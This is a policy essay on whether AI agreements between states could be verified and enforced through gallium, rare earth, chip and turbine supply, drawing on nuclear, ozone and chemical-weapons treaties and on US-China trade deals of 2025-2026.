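Even perfect measurements of the total would not show what the gallium was used for. On the IEA projection, data centres would use only about a tenth of the world's gallium. The rest goes into LEDs, phones, solar cells, radars and other products. A state could record 390 kilograms of gallium for AI as gallium for LEDs, and inspectors would have to trace the metal into the LED factories to detect the false record. A state that secretly doubled its construction of AI data centres might raise its gallium use by only about 10 per cent, which is less than the revision to China's output.

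Military uses would be a particular problem. Under the usual nuclear safeguards agreement, a state can withdraw material from inspection for a permitted military purpose, such as fuelling submarine reactors, after making an arrangement with the IAEA. Governments would surely want a similar exemption for the gallium in their radars. A chip maker could then draw on the exempt stock.

Existing stocks are also large compared with what AI needs. The 3.4 tonnes of gallium that American users hold would be enough for about 870,000 accelerators, and the Survey has no figure for the government's stockpile. Recycling plants around the world can also recover about 280 tonnes of high-purity gallium a year from manufacturing scrap, a third as much as primary producers made in 2024. The same kilogram can pass through a factory several times, so inspectors would have to measure the scrap as carefully as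 the new metal.

A state could also produce gallium without declaring it. Bauxite contains about 50 parts per million of gallium. A refinery that recovered a tenth of that would need 78,000 tonnes of bauxite, about one large shipload, to produce 390 kilograms. Or the state could avoid most of the accounting by using silicon power converters.

Nuclear accountancy avoids some of these difficulties because it excludes mining and ore processing and can stop once material is too diluted to recover. States can also ask the IAEA to exempt plutonium or enriched uranium when instruments contain only grams of it. AI hardware contains gallium and rare earths in similarly small, scattered amounts. Accountancy also works only at plants that inspectors know about. After the IAEA discovered undeclared nuclear work in the early 1990s, it had to seek wider powers to look for hidden sites.

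### What export paperwork reveals

The case for tracing is stronger when it relies on documents instead of weights. Under China's Notice 61, each company that exported or passed on a controlled item would have had to give the next recipient a signed declaration of compliance. Inspectors could in principle follow these declarations from a refinery to a chip factory.

Inspectors could learn little about quantities from the declarations. MOFCOM's template has blanks for the item's name and for the percentage of its value that comes from controlled Chinese rare earths, but no separate blank for quantity. If a sputtering target worth $2,000 had a declared yttrium share of 1 per cent, the yttrium would account for $20, which at November 2026 prices would buy about 2.2 kilograms of oxide in China but only 17 grams in Europe. Each company would also give its declaration to the next company, not to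 a government, so inspectors would have to collect one from every firm in the chain. Few companies had probably issued any before China suspended the notice.

Licence applications are more useful because they all go to one ministry and identify the buyer and the purpose. Like the Carnegie Endowment, Nath and Bean, in *China’s Critical Mineral Export Controls*, think that officials were using them partly to map China's customers. Their evidence is that there were no reports of China blocking a sale under the new licences until September 2024. An official might notice an unfamiliar company ordering magnets for lithography machines and have good reason to investigate what it was building, but the application would not show how many chips the company's customers make.

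Only China would get these leads unless it chose to share them. Its export licences also do not cover its own industry, because a Chinese factory does not need one to buy Chinese gallium. American negotiators would have little reason to accept this as verification of an agreement between the United States and China, since Beijing would learn about American suppliers while Washington would learn nothing about Chinese ones.

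Companies also object to sharing confidential information. Nath and Bean report that China's graphite licences required a detailed analysis of the end use and other confidential information, which discouraged some firms from buying Chinese graphite. A chip maker has more to lose, because its orders for sputtering targets indicate which metals it deposits on its wafers, and changes in the orders could reveal a new process or a planned expansion. This information goes to a ministry of the Chinese government, which is trying to build up the chip maker's Chinese rivals.

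An international inspectorate might reduce these fears by reading the records at the company's premises. Baker and colleagues suggest this for the logs of measuring devices in data centres, following IAEA practice. Chinese companies would have to open their records to inspectors on the same terms.

### Diamond certificates

The Kimberley Process has used trade certificates for rough diamonds since 2003. Governments set it up, with help from diamond companies and campaign groups, to stop rebel armies from using the diamonds to pay for wars. Every parcel must cross borders in a sealed container with a numbered government certificate, and members may trade rough diamonds only with other members. Members also publish their production and trade figures, so outsiders can do a crude version of the accounting used for nuclear material.

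In 2004, a comparison of production and exports showed that the Republic of Congo was exporting far more diamonds than its mines could produce. The country could not explain where the rest came from, so the Kimberley Process expelled it, then readmitted it three years later.

The certificates have done less to stop smuggling. The Process suspended the Central African Republic in 2013, after rebels seized power. A United Nations panel estimated that smugglers had taken 140,000 carats out of the country by late 2014. A smuggler who mixes smuggled stones into a neighbouring country's production can export them with a genuine certificate. The certificates also cover only rough diamonds, so the paper trail ends when the stones are cut.

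Gallium would be harder to certify than diamonds because gallium from two refineries can be melted into one batch, while a diamond stays a separate object until somebody cuts it. The Congolese discrepancy was also very large, whereas 390 kilograms is about 0.04 per cent of China's yearly gallium output.

### Counting parts instead

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) comes closest to proposing that inspectors trace the inputs to chips. It suggests that an international body, perhaps modelled on the IAEA, monitor key materials, tools and components for chip-making. The purpose is to prevent secret production, which would not require an exact count. An order for etching equipment from a country with no declared chip factory would be suspicious whatever its size. But Koopmanschap and Barten expect a secret factory to remain larger and easier to find than the data centre it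 would supply, so tracing its inputs may add little for now.

The tools and components in this proposal are much easier to count than the materials. High-bandwidth memory is probably the best candidate, since most of it goes into AI accelerators and inspectors could count the stacks as nuclear inspectors count fuel assemblies. An H100 uses five stacks and a B200 uses eight. If inspectors found 500,000 stacks missing, enough for 100,000 H100s, they would know to within a factor of two how many accelerators to look for.

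A factory that wanted to cheat would probably report usable stacks as waste. If packaging ruined 5 per cent of the 500,000 stacks but the factory reported 10 per cent, it could divert 25,000 stacks, enough for 5,000 H100s. The IAEA lists overstated discards among the ways to conceal a diversion of nuclear material. As with nuclear material, inspectors would have to see the discarded stacks.

EUV lithography machines are even easier to count, because ASML has sold only a few hundred and services them itself. But counting them reveals little about how many AI chips are made, since the same machines print processors for phones. About 60 processors the size of an H100 fit on a wafer. If a third of them failed testing, 100,000 working processors would take 2,500 wafers, and a large factory can process 100,000 wafers a month. The count would also miss Huawei's chips, because China has no EUV machines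 and its factories use older lithography machines.

Inspectors could count chips most directly at the packaging plant, where workers join the processor to its memory. Scher and Thiergart describe a chain of custody in which firms document every transfer of a component, backed by factory inspections and inventory audits. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would start monitoring at fabrication and halt production at any plant that inspectors could not track. Either system would need access to factories in China as well as Taiwan and South Korea, because China is developing its own high-bandwidth memory, which would not appear in the records of SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron.

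## Treaties that made supply depend on membership

A government that opens its chip factories to inspectors will want something in return. Several past agreements rewarded members with access to a material, or denied it to states that stayed out. Their drafters set the terms of supply in advance, whereas the Arab producers in 1973 and China in 2010 acted in the middle of a dispute. The oldest examples concern uranium.

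### Buying up the world's uranium

In 1944 the United States and Britain set up the Combined Development Trust to buy uranium and thorium around the world. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American atomic bomb project, wanted to use the ore and keep it from the Soviet Union. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Combined Development Trust* (2014), his staff studied deposits in more than fifty countries, and the project passed tens of millions of dollars through his personal bank account to hide the spending from Congress.

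The Belgian Congo was the most important source. *The Belgian Minister for Foreign Affairs (Spaak) to the American Ambassador* (Spaak, 1944) set out the agreement. Belgium would supply ore containing about 1,560 tonnes of uranium oxide and then give the two governments first refusal on the colony's uranium and thorium for ten more years. If they used the ore to produce energy commercially, they would let Belgium take part on equitable terms. The Trust therefore compensated its main supplier partly with a promised share of the technology.

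In *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman* (December 1945), Groves reported that the Trust's countries then controlled 97 per cent of uranium output, almost as large a share as China now has of gallium. But that figure covered only existing producers. Groves thought the Trust controlled 35 per cent of the large low-grade deposits that a government might develop in ten years or more, whatever the cost, and that Russia and Argentina controlled the rest. He also thought that an atomic programme could work with as little as 100 tons of uranium and thorium, and that nobody could control the whole world supply. The Trust's supervising committee nevertheless reaffirmed its policy of seeking exclusive control of every deposit, according to the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee*.

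The Soviet Union was willing to do the extra work needed to get uranium elsewhere. In November 1945 it signed a secret uranium treaty with Czechoslovakia that resembled the Belgian one, according to the Historical Association, and it also mined in East Germany and worked poor deposits at home. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) reports that Soviet ore often contained only 1 or 2 per cent uranium, while the Americans had a near-monopoly of ore with 50 per cent or more. Soviet plants therefore had to process at least 50 tonnes of such ore for each tonne of uranium, compared with two tonnes or less of the rich ore. This handicapped the programme, but by 1948 the mines were producing enough, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949.

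Confidence in the ore monopoly also misled American intelligence. In early 1947 a source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, East Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, while the United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. The only plausible use for so much calcium was to make uranium metal, perhaps 60 tons a month. CIA analysts discounted the report because they thought the Soviet Union had too little ore for such a programme. Five days before the first Soviet test, they still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb. Inspectors who judged a state's AI capacity by its known mineral supplies could make the same mistake.

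### The plan for international ownership

In March 1946, a board of consultants to the US government proposed that an international body own the world's uranium and thorium. David Lilienthal chaired the board, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer shaped its main idea. Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, led the committee that endorsed the plan.

Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* gives good reasons for the consultants' view that control was feasible. Uranium was the only natural material that could sustain a nuclear chain reaction. Rich deposits formed only under special geological conditions, so surveyors could concentrate on a limited area. Uranium also had little commercial use at the time, so controlling it would harm few industries.

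Under the plan, an Atomic Development Authority would own or lease every useful deposit and run all the mines and refineries. It would also operate the plants that produced material suitable for bombs. The Authority would treat some fuel to make it hard to use in a weapon, and governments could then lease that fuel for safer reactors.

This arrangement would have made inspection much simpler, because any uranium mine not run by the Authority would have been a violation. If governments could mine uranium for peaceful purposes, inspectors would have to find out what each mine's output was for. The draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues has a similar rule for chips, under which any unmonitored group of chips above a small size would be a breach, whatever its owner was computing. Such a rule could not work for gallium while LED and radar makers need it.

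The consultants left out penalties to avoid suggesting that they distrusted the Soviet Union. Bernard Baruch, who presented the plan to the United Nations in June 1946, added "immediate and certain" punishment that no member of the Security Council could veto. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, rejected any weakening of the veto and proposed banning nuclear weapons first and discussing controls afterwards. The United States would not give up its bombs until controls were working. Neither side changed its position in the next six months, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*.

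The Soviet position on inspection softened a little in November, when Stalin approved a proposal for special inspection bodies. But these would have worked within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto. On 31 December the UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then blocked them.

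A compromise on the veto would probably not have saved the plan. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* recounts that Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and that Gromyko later said he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. The promised reward was also a weak incentive. The consultants expected the Authority to need several years before it could license any power reactors, and the Soviet Union was already finding its own ore.

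### Conditions on nuclear exports

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 left uranium under national control but put conditions on its sale. Article III, in the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, forbids members from supplying nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process or use it, to any state without nuclear weapons unless the material is under IAEA safeguards. In return, Article IV gives members the right to take part in "the fullest possible exchange" of peaceful nuclear technology.

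The export rule had two large gaps. A state outside the treaty could accept safeguards on an imported reactor and still build a bomb with material from an uninspected one. France, a major exporter, had also refused to sign the treaty, so other suppliers had reason to fear that it would take their customers by requiring fewer safeguards.

In May 1974 India, which had refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty, exploded a nuclear device it described as peaceful. Canada had supplied the reactor that produced the plutonium, and the United States had supplied the reactor's heavy water. The American secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, admitted to his Canadian counterpart that the American safeguards had been "lousy". The main suppliers then began secret talks that led to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its seven founders included the Soviet Union as well as the United States, Canada and France.

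France was the hardest to recruit, according to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014). French officials did not want to join what poorer countries would see as a cartel, and West Germany and Japan were unlikely to join without France. Kissinger won the French over by promising that the group would decide by consensus, which allowed the most reluctant supplier to limit how strict the rules became. Canada wanted full-scope safeguards, which require a buyer to accept inspection of all its nuclear activities, not only the imported items. France objected, and the group adopted the requirement only in the early 1990s, after the Gulf War exposed the extent of Iraq's nuclear programme.

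In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from that requirement, although India had nuclear weapons and had not joined the NPT. India had agreed to separate its civilian nuclear sites from its military ones and to accept IAEA safeguards on the civilian sites. It had also promised not to sell enrichment or reprocessing technology to states that lacked it, and to continue its halt on nuclear tests. In return, the *Text of the India-related waiver by the Nuclear Suppliers’ Group (NSG)* (2008) allowed members to sell India nuclear goods for the inspected sites.

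The decision was formally unanimous, but WILPF, a peace organisation, accused the United States of strong-arming six governments that had opposed the deal. India's prime minister, Manmohan Singh, welcomed the decision as the end of his country's "decades long isolation" (Singh, 2008, *Statement by Prime Minister Dr. Manmohan Singh on the Nuclear Suppliers Group*).

India waited 34 years for the exemption and kept its nuclear weapons. The suppliers got some restraint from India in exchange for fuel and reactors, though imported fuel for civilian reactors could also free more of India's own scarce uranium for weapons. The exemption also made the rule harder to defend. China, which had joined the group in 2004, later sold Pakistan two more reactors, arguing that an earlier agreement covered them.

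Another weakness is that a member can leave the NPT at three months' notice and keep what suppliers have already taught its engineers. North Korea, for example, joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

Even so, only four states have nuclear weapons besides the five that the NPT recognises. Alliances and American pressure on friendly governments probably explain much of this, but the export rules also made a bomb slower and more expensive to build. They worked best on governments that wanted power stations more than weapons.

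### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the most successful example. Its members agreed to phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. CFCs were then common in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam.

UNEP's *Article 4* gives the current rules for trade with states outside the Protocol. Starting in 1990, members had to ban imports of the first group of chemicals from these states, and starting in 1993, exports to them. The export ban originally applied only to developing countries that had joined, but members later extended it to all members and added more chemicals. They also agreed to list products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators, and to stop importing these products from non-members.

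An exception made the rule fairer by letting a state that had not joined trade if a meeting of the members found that it was following the same limits and had reported its data. A state also could not escape the rule by accepting only the easier limits, because it counted as an outsider for any chemicals whose limits it had not accepted.

In Policy Exchange's *Negotiating the next climate change treaty* (2009), the economist Scott Barrett explains why the trade ban worked. Members feared that production would move to countries without limits, and that they would lose business while the ozone layer would be no better off. Outsiders could see that members would therefore want to impose the ban, which made the threat credible enough that members never had to carry it out.

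It also grew stronger with each new member. As Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* describes, the refrigerant market open to outsiders shrank as more countries joined, until staying out made little sense. In a simple version of the argument, a state joins when

s × T > c

where s is the share of the world market inside the treaty, T is what the state would lose if it were shut out of the whole market, and c is what joining costs it after any payments. Suppose that T is $100 million a year and c is $40 million. The state joins once members make up more than 40 per cent of the market. A payment of $30 million a year would lower that to 10 per cent.

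Such a treaty is hard to start because, under the formula, s is zero when there are no members, so outsiders lose nothing. The drafters therefore made the Protocol take effect only after at least 11 parties, with two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it. From 1990, members also paid developing countries the agreed extra cost of complying, a total of more than $2.5 billion by 2009. India had planned to expand its CFC production and at first refused to join, but it joined in 1992.

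Barrett acknowledges that the Protocol had unusually favourable conditions. Ozone loss harms every country, replacing the chemicals was fairly cheap, and the companies that made them were well placed to sell the substitutes. Since members never had to use the ban, nobody can measure how much it contributed to the Protocol's success.

Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, is much more doubtful about copying the ban to enforce limits on greenhouse gases. He warns that powerful trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy, and that customs officers would struggle to work out the emissions from making each product. The ozone negotiators met a similar problem when they considered a ban on goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFCs. Experts judged it unworkable, and members never adopted it.

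The trade ban on outsiders also did little to stop cheating by members. Emissions of one banned CFC began to rise again around 2013, and scientists later used air measurements to trace much of the increase to the east of China, a member since 1991.

### Chemicals that can become weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, restricts supply according to how closely a chemical is tied to weapons.

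| Group | Examples | Sales to states outside the Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, VX | Banned from the start |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and in making mustard gas | Banned since 2000 |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, used in plastics and once as a war gas | Allowed if the buyer's government certifies the end use |
| Unlisted | Chlorine | No special rule |

Most of the world's chemical industry is in member states, so the bans gave companies a reason to press their governments to join. In the United States, the industry's main trade association warned that staying out could put up to $600 million in annual exports at risk. The Senate approved the treaty in April 1997, five days before it took effect. Today 193 states belong, and only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan do not.

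Syria's case shows how little a supply rule can do about a common material. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under threat of American air strikes after a sarin attack near Damascus, and declared its stocks for destruction. International investigators later found that its forces had used chlorine as a weapon after joining. Chlorine is used to purify drinking water and make many industrial products, so no treaty could sensibly cut off a country's supply. Investigators also blamed Syria for a sarin attack in 2017, so membership did not reliably prevent the use of even a listed chemical.

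### Testing minerals, power equipment and chips

The Montreal and chemical rules did better than the early uranium schemes mainly because the material was specific to the banned activity, the main suppliers agreed, members gained from joining, and the rules applied to everyone. Five cases are too few to prove that a treaty needs all four conditions.

| Rule | Specific material | Suppliers agreed | Members gained | Same rules for all |
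|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined Development Trust | Yes, at the time | No, the Soviet Union found its own ore | Belgium did | No |
| Acheson-Lilienthal plan | Yes, at the time | No | Too little to attract Stalin | In the end, but the United States would have disarmed last |
| NPT and Nuclear Suppliers Group | Partly, because reactors use it too | Mostly, after 1975 | Yes, if they wanted reactors | No, with five nuclear powers and an exemption for India |
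| Montreal Protocol | Yes | Yes | Yes, with payments | Yes, with more time for poorer countries |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Yes for nerve agents, no for chlorine | Yes | Yes, through trade | Yes |

Minerals are not very specific to AI, which uses so little of them that a ban on sales to non-members would mostly hurt makers of lights, cars and radars. Yttrium and lithography magnets raise the same difficulty as the circuit boards, because factories use them to make chips but the finished chips do not contain them. Transformers and gas turbines are not specific to AI either, since they supply whole cities. AI accelerators are much more specific, but an agreement would probably allow most of their uses, as with uranium, whereas CFCs could be eliminated altogether. A rule for chips would therefore look more like the NPT's, which offers supply in exchange for inspection.

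China could set a supply rule for heavy rare earths without having to win over another supplier, as was necessary with France. But the rule would bind only China's customers, because China could not be penalised by its own embargo. In 1946 the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, condemned the Baruch plan as a device to preserve the American monopoly, and American negotiators could say much the same of a mineral rule run from Beijing. A rule for large turbines would need the agreement of three allied governments, and transformers have too many makers for suppliers to agree on one.

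A treaty that made chip supply depend on membership would need the consent of the United States, the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and probably Japan. Each could demand a veto, as France did, and some would lose valuable sales. Huawei is the obvious outside supplier. For now it makes too few chips for most buyers to replace those from member countries, but that could change, as it did with Soviet uranium, which looked negligible in 1945.

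Members could gain from all three inputs. Reliable yttrium at the Chinese price would benefit any country that builds jet engines, though the benefit would shrink once new yttrium plants opened. A Gulf state might value an early place in the queue for gas turbines. Chips would be the biggest attraction for states that want AI but cannot make the hardware, much as reactors were under the NPT. Chips would also attract China, but the United States already has them, so its gain would have to come from China's restraint.

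The Montreal threat was credible because members had their own reason to carry it out, and this would also be true of a threat to withhold chips. If members limited large training runs, developers could move them to a country outside the agreement. Refusing to sell that country chips would help prevent this, so members would have reason to do it even if they lost some sales. Refusing to sell it yttrium would do much less, because the country could still import finished chips.

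Minerals, chips and turbines are not currently sold under rules that apply equally to all countries. China has adjusted its mineral exports in response to political disputes, the United States restricts chips by country, and no government offers turbines in return for good conduct on AI. The Montreal Protocol made an exception to its trade restrictions for countries that followed its limits without joining. This suggests a better model, in which any state can buy if it accepts inspection and stays within the agreed limits. If China complied, it would be entitled to chips that the United States now denies it. China and the United States might also ask for privileges like those the Non-Proliferation Treaty gives the five nuclear powers, which would make it harder to persuade other countries that the rules were fair.

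North Korea's withdrawal suggests that members must also keep needing the supply for such a treaty to work. A refrigerator that leaks CFCs needs refilling, and a reactor needs new fuel every year or two. Chip factories need yttrium regularly, but transformers and accelerators keep working for years after delivery. A state that joined, bought a large stock of accelerators and then left could finish a training run long before it needed more.

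## Whether supply could be tied to an AI agreement

A state will keep to an AI agreement to protect its supplies only if it believes that it would lose them by cheating and keep them by complying. An agreement would mainly restrain the United States and China, and each depends on supplies that the other controls. So far, though, they have used that control to bargain over tariffs, soybeans and student visas.

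### Which way each lever points

Withholding Chinese minerals puts pressure on the United States, Japan and Europe, while withholding advanced chips and chipmaking machines puts pressure on China. An agreement that relied on minerals alone could therefore penalise an American breach but not a Chinese one, and one that relied on chips alone could penalise only a Chinese breach.

China can withhold export permits by itself, but the United States needs its allies to make a chip embargo work. The Carnegie Endowment uses the term "mutually assured disruption" to describe how both sides could cut each other off. It notes that the United States and the Soviet Union had no such leverage during the Cold War because their economies were separate from the start.

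Using either lever for AI would be issue linkage, which means making a concession in one area depend on conduct in another. The two governments already do this, and their deals since 2025 give some idea of what they will trade for what.

### What the two governments have traded

In June 2025, after Chinese licensing left factories short of magnets, Trump announced that China would speed up supplies and that the United States would stop trying to revoke Chinese students' visas. Beijing had not confirmed these terms when *How critical minerals give China an edge in trade negotiations with U.S.* (Mistreanu, 2025) reported them.

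The truce of October 2025 was much broader. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), China would suspend that month's new controls and issue general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite. It would also buy soybeans, suspend retaliatory tariffs and end its investigations of American chip companies. In return, the United States kept its highest tariffs on hold for another year. It also dropped a planned 100 per cent tariff, Fortune (2025) reported.

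As one concession, Washington paused its "affiliates rule" for a year. The rule extends the export restrictions on a listed company to firms it owns, so the pause made it easier for subsidiaries of restricted Chinese companies to buy American technology. This is the closest the two governments came to swapping minerals for chips, but the rule covers many other goods and Washington did not promise to sell any chips.

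The truce also linked trade to a non-trade issue. The United States had imposed a tariff on Chinese goods over fentanyl, a synthetic opioid. China promised to stop shipping North America certain chemicals used to make the drug, and the United States cut the tariff by 10 percentage points.

The terms on minerals became vaguer in 2026. The White House had announced in 2025 that China would "effectively eliminate" its export controls. After the Beijing summit in May 2026, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) listed only a Chinese promise to "address U.S. concerns" about shortages of minerals, including yttrium and scandium. Aaj TV's *White House gets small rare earth win* interprets the new wording as a tacit admission that the controls are permanent. Official Chinese accounts of the summit did not mention minerals. The Asia Group's *Washington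 and Beijing Produce Divergent Readouts on Trump-Xi Summit* (2026) suggests that Beijing wanted to keep its flexibility and bargaining power.

| Meeting | Minerals | Tariffs and technology | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busan, October 2025 | China suspends new controls and promises general licences | US cuts tariffs and pauses the affiliates rule | Nothing |
| Beijing, May 2026 | China will "address" American concerns | New boards for trade and investment | Nothing |
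| Washington, September 2026 | Talks continue on returning shipments to "appropriate levels" | Plan for lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods each way; truce extended by two months | A dialogue and a channel for incidents |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | No breakthrough | No new trade deal; US had tightened chip controls three days earlier | "Minimum guardrails" and human involvement in military decisions |

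No official statement from these meetings offers minerals in return for a promise about AI. The two subjects appeared in one package only in September, and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), citing the White House fact sheet, reports them as separate items. The negotiators may have linked them in private, but they had little need to, since both governments seem to have wanted the AI channel for its own sake.

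### What they agreed on AI

At the September summit, the United States and China made two modest commitments on AI, to hold talks about its risks and benefits and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. The two governments also published different names for the subject. The White House announced that both would call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) calls the new forum the "AI Dialogue".

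In Shenzhen in November, Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for AI but had not defined them, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, added that the leaders had agreed to involve humans in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him referring first to "any military decisions" and then to "major military actions", which are very different commitments. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the understanding will work. The *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (Xinhua, 2026), which the two leaders issued jointly with Russia that day, covers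 nuclear war and fuel supplies but not AI or minerals.

These commitments give a supplier almost nothing to enforce. An incident channel hardly needs a penalty, because both sides benefit from using it. The promise about military decisions might need one, but to verify it, inspectors would have to learn how armed forces use software in weapons and command posts, which no government is likely to allow. Neither state has agreed to limit training runs or computing capacity.

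Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip controls. The new rule requires licences for advanced chips going to companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, because they might be diverted to China. It also limits Chinese customers' ability to rent such chips in data centres abroad. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry called the restrictions "typical economic coercion". The commerce ministry accused Washington of departing from the leaders' consensus and threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

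American officials can defend the rule as a response to smuggling. But Chinese officials agreed to talk about AI risks in September and lost access to chips in November, so they have little reason to think that cooperating on AI will bring them chips. The Americans have a similar grievance about rare earths. *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026) reports that nearly a year after the truce, American officials said Chinese deliveries were still falling short.

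### When other disputes interrupt supply

The condition for compliance given earlier, p × L > G, assumes that a state that complies keeps its supply. If the supplier may cut it off for other reasons, the condition becomes

V × (a − b) > G

where V is the value of the supply to the state, a is the probability of keeping it after complying, b is the probability of keeping it after cheating, and G is the gain from cheating.

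If a breach has a 50 per cent chance of ending the supply and nothing else can interrupt it, a is 1, b is 0.5 and the difference is 0.5. If four unrelated disputes also each have a 20 per cent chance of stopping the supply that year, the probability of keeping it falls to 0.8⁴, or about 0.41, after complying and to about 0.20 after cheating. The difference is then about 0.2, so the other disputes have removed more than half of the deterrent, even though the supplier punishes breaches as before.

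Disputes over tariffs, chip controls and Taiwan have all led China to restrict mineral exports since 2024. Daniel Kritenbrink, a former American diplomat, told Mistreanu that China can turn the "spigot on and off at will". Wang Yiwei of Renmin University in Beijing said that China might lift its controls only if the United States removed all its trade-war tariffs. On that view, full American compliance with an AI agreement would not be enough to restore supply.

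The fentanyl tariff is the best evidence against this pessimism. The United States set a condition, China took a step that outsiders could check, and the United States removed part of the tariff. By September 2026 China had added controls on two more chemicals, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). But banning a few chemicals was a small concession for China, and either government could see giving up a large training run as a much bigger one.

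China and the United States could also promise not to use certain minerals and chips in any other dispute. They have no standing body to oversee such a promise, since their new Board of Trade handles only non-sensitive goods and the AI dialogue is for exchanging views. The promise would also require China to give up its strongest response to tariffs and the United States to stop using chip controls simply to stay ahead.

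### A standing exchange of minerals for chips

The friendliest design would be a yearly exchange in which China licenses agreed amounts of yttrium, gallium and magnets, and the United States and its allies license an agreed number of accelerators. Both flows would continue as long as inspectors found that both countries were within the AI limits. This would work only if each side valued what it received more than it disliked the limits, and needed to keep buying.

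The argument for tying supply to an AI agreement is that it can make a deal possible where separate talks would fail. Suppose a reliable supply of minerals is worth 10 points to the United States, and China loses 4 points in bargaining power by providing it. Suppose also that chips are worth 10 points to China, and the United States loses 6 points in advantage by providing them. Neither government would give its goods away, but if they trade, the United States gains a net 4 points and China a net 6. Each could then accept an AI limit whose harm to it was smaller than that gain.

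China's demand for the chips on offer is doubtful, however. Bessent said that the H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, was the most advanced China could buy with a licence, and that Chinese companies had ordered few because China was building its own chip industry. Better chips would be more tempting, but selling them could narrow America's technological lead, which Bessent called the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. High-bandwidth memory might tempt China even more, since Huawei is short of it, but selling it would help Huawei replace American chips.

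China could also stockpile accelerators and then leave the agreement, because accelerators last longer than yttrium supplies. If it bought 500,000 H100-equivalents a year and left after two years, it would have a million, enough to complete a run of 10²⁷ operations in about 29 days. American companies would have only the yttrium they had stockpiled.

The United States could avoid this by renting out computing instead of selling chips. A Chinese developer would use accelerators in a data centre in Malaysia, for example, and the owner could cut off the developer's access the same day. Rented computing is probably the most controllable thing Washington could offer, but the rule of November 2026 restricts it. Chinese officials might not want it either, because their AI companies would depend on foreign data centre owners.

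Chips could also be designed to stop working unless someone renews their licence. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, discuss AI chips with an added security processor that can prove what the chip has done or restrict what it will do. They warn that one bloc could exploit flaws in the licensing mechanism to restrict another bloc's chips in unexpected ways. They also expect that existing commercial security chips would often not be secure enough, so a trustworthy version may be years away.

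### Automatic suspension after a violation

Under a second design, the parties would agree in advance that supplies will stop when an inspection body finds a breach and resume when the breach ends. This design requires evidence that the suppliers accept, national laws that let the suspension take effect without a new political decision, and an input whose loss would hurt the offender.

The main attraction of a published rule is that it would state clearly both the offence and the remedy. A supplier reluctant to lose sales would also find it harder to back out. By contrast, China has often punished trading partners without admitting it, for example by blocking Norwegian salmon in 2010 and Philippine bananas in 2012, as the Carnegie Endowment recounts.

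The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had a mechanism for restoring sanctions. If a party reported a serious breach to the UN Security Council, the old sanctions returned after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so no ally of Iran could veto their return. Britain, France and Germany used the mechanism in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September. The procedure worked as its drafters intended, but Russia and China, two of Iran's most important partners, called the move invalid and refused to recognise the sanctions.

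An AI agreement would have a worse version of this problem, because the countries most likely to violate it are also the main suppliers of minerals and chips. China would have to suspend mineral exports if inspectors accused the United States, and the United States and its allies would have to suspend chip exports if inspectors accused China. Each side would act quickly on a finding against its rival but reject one against itself.

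The findings could also be wrong. Suppose states cheat in 5 per cent of years, and inspectors detect 90 per cent of breaches but raise a false alarm in 5 per cent of honest years. If they monitored 20 states for 100 years, they would detect 90 of the 100 breaches and wrongly accuse a state 95 times. More than half of the suspensions would punish a state that had not cheated that year.

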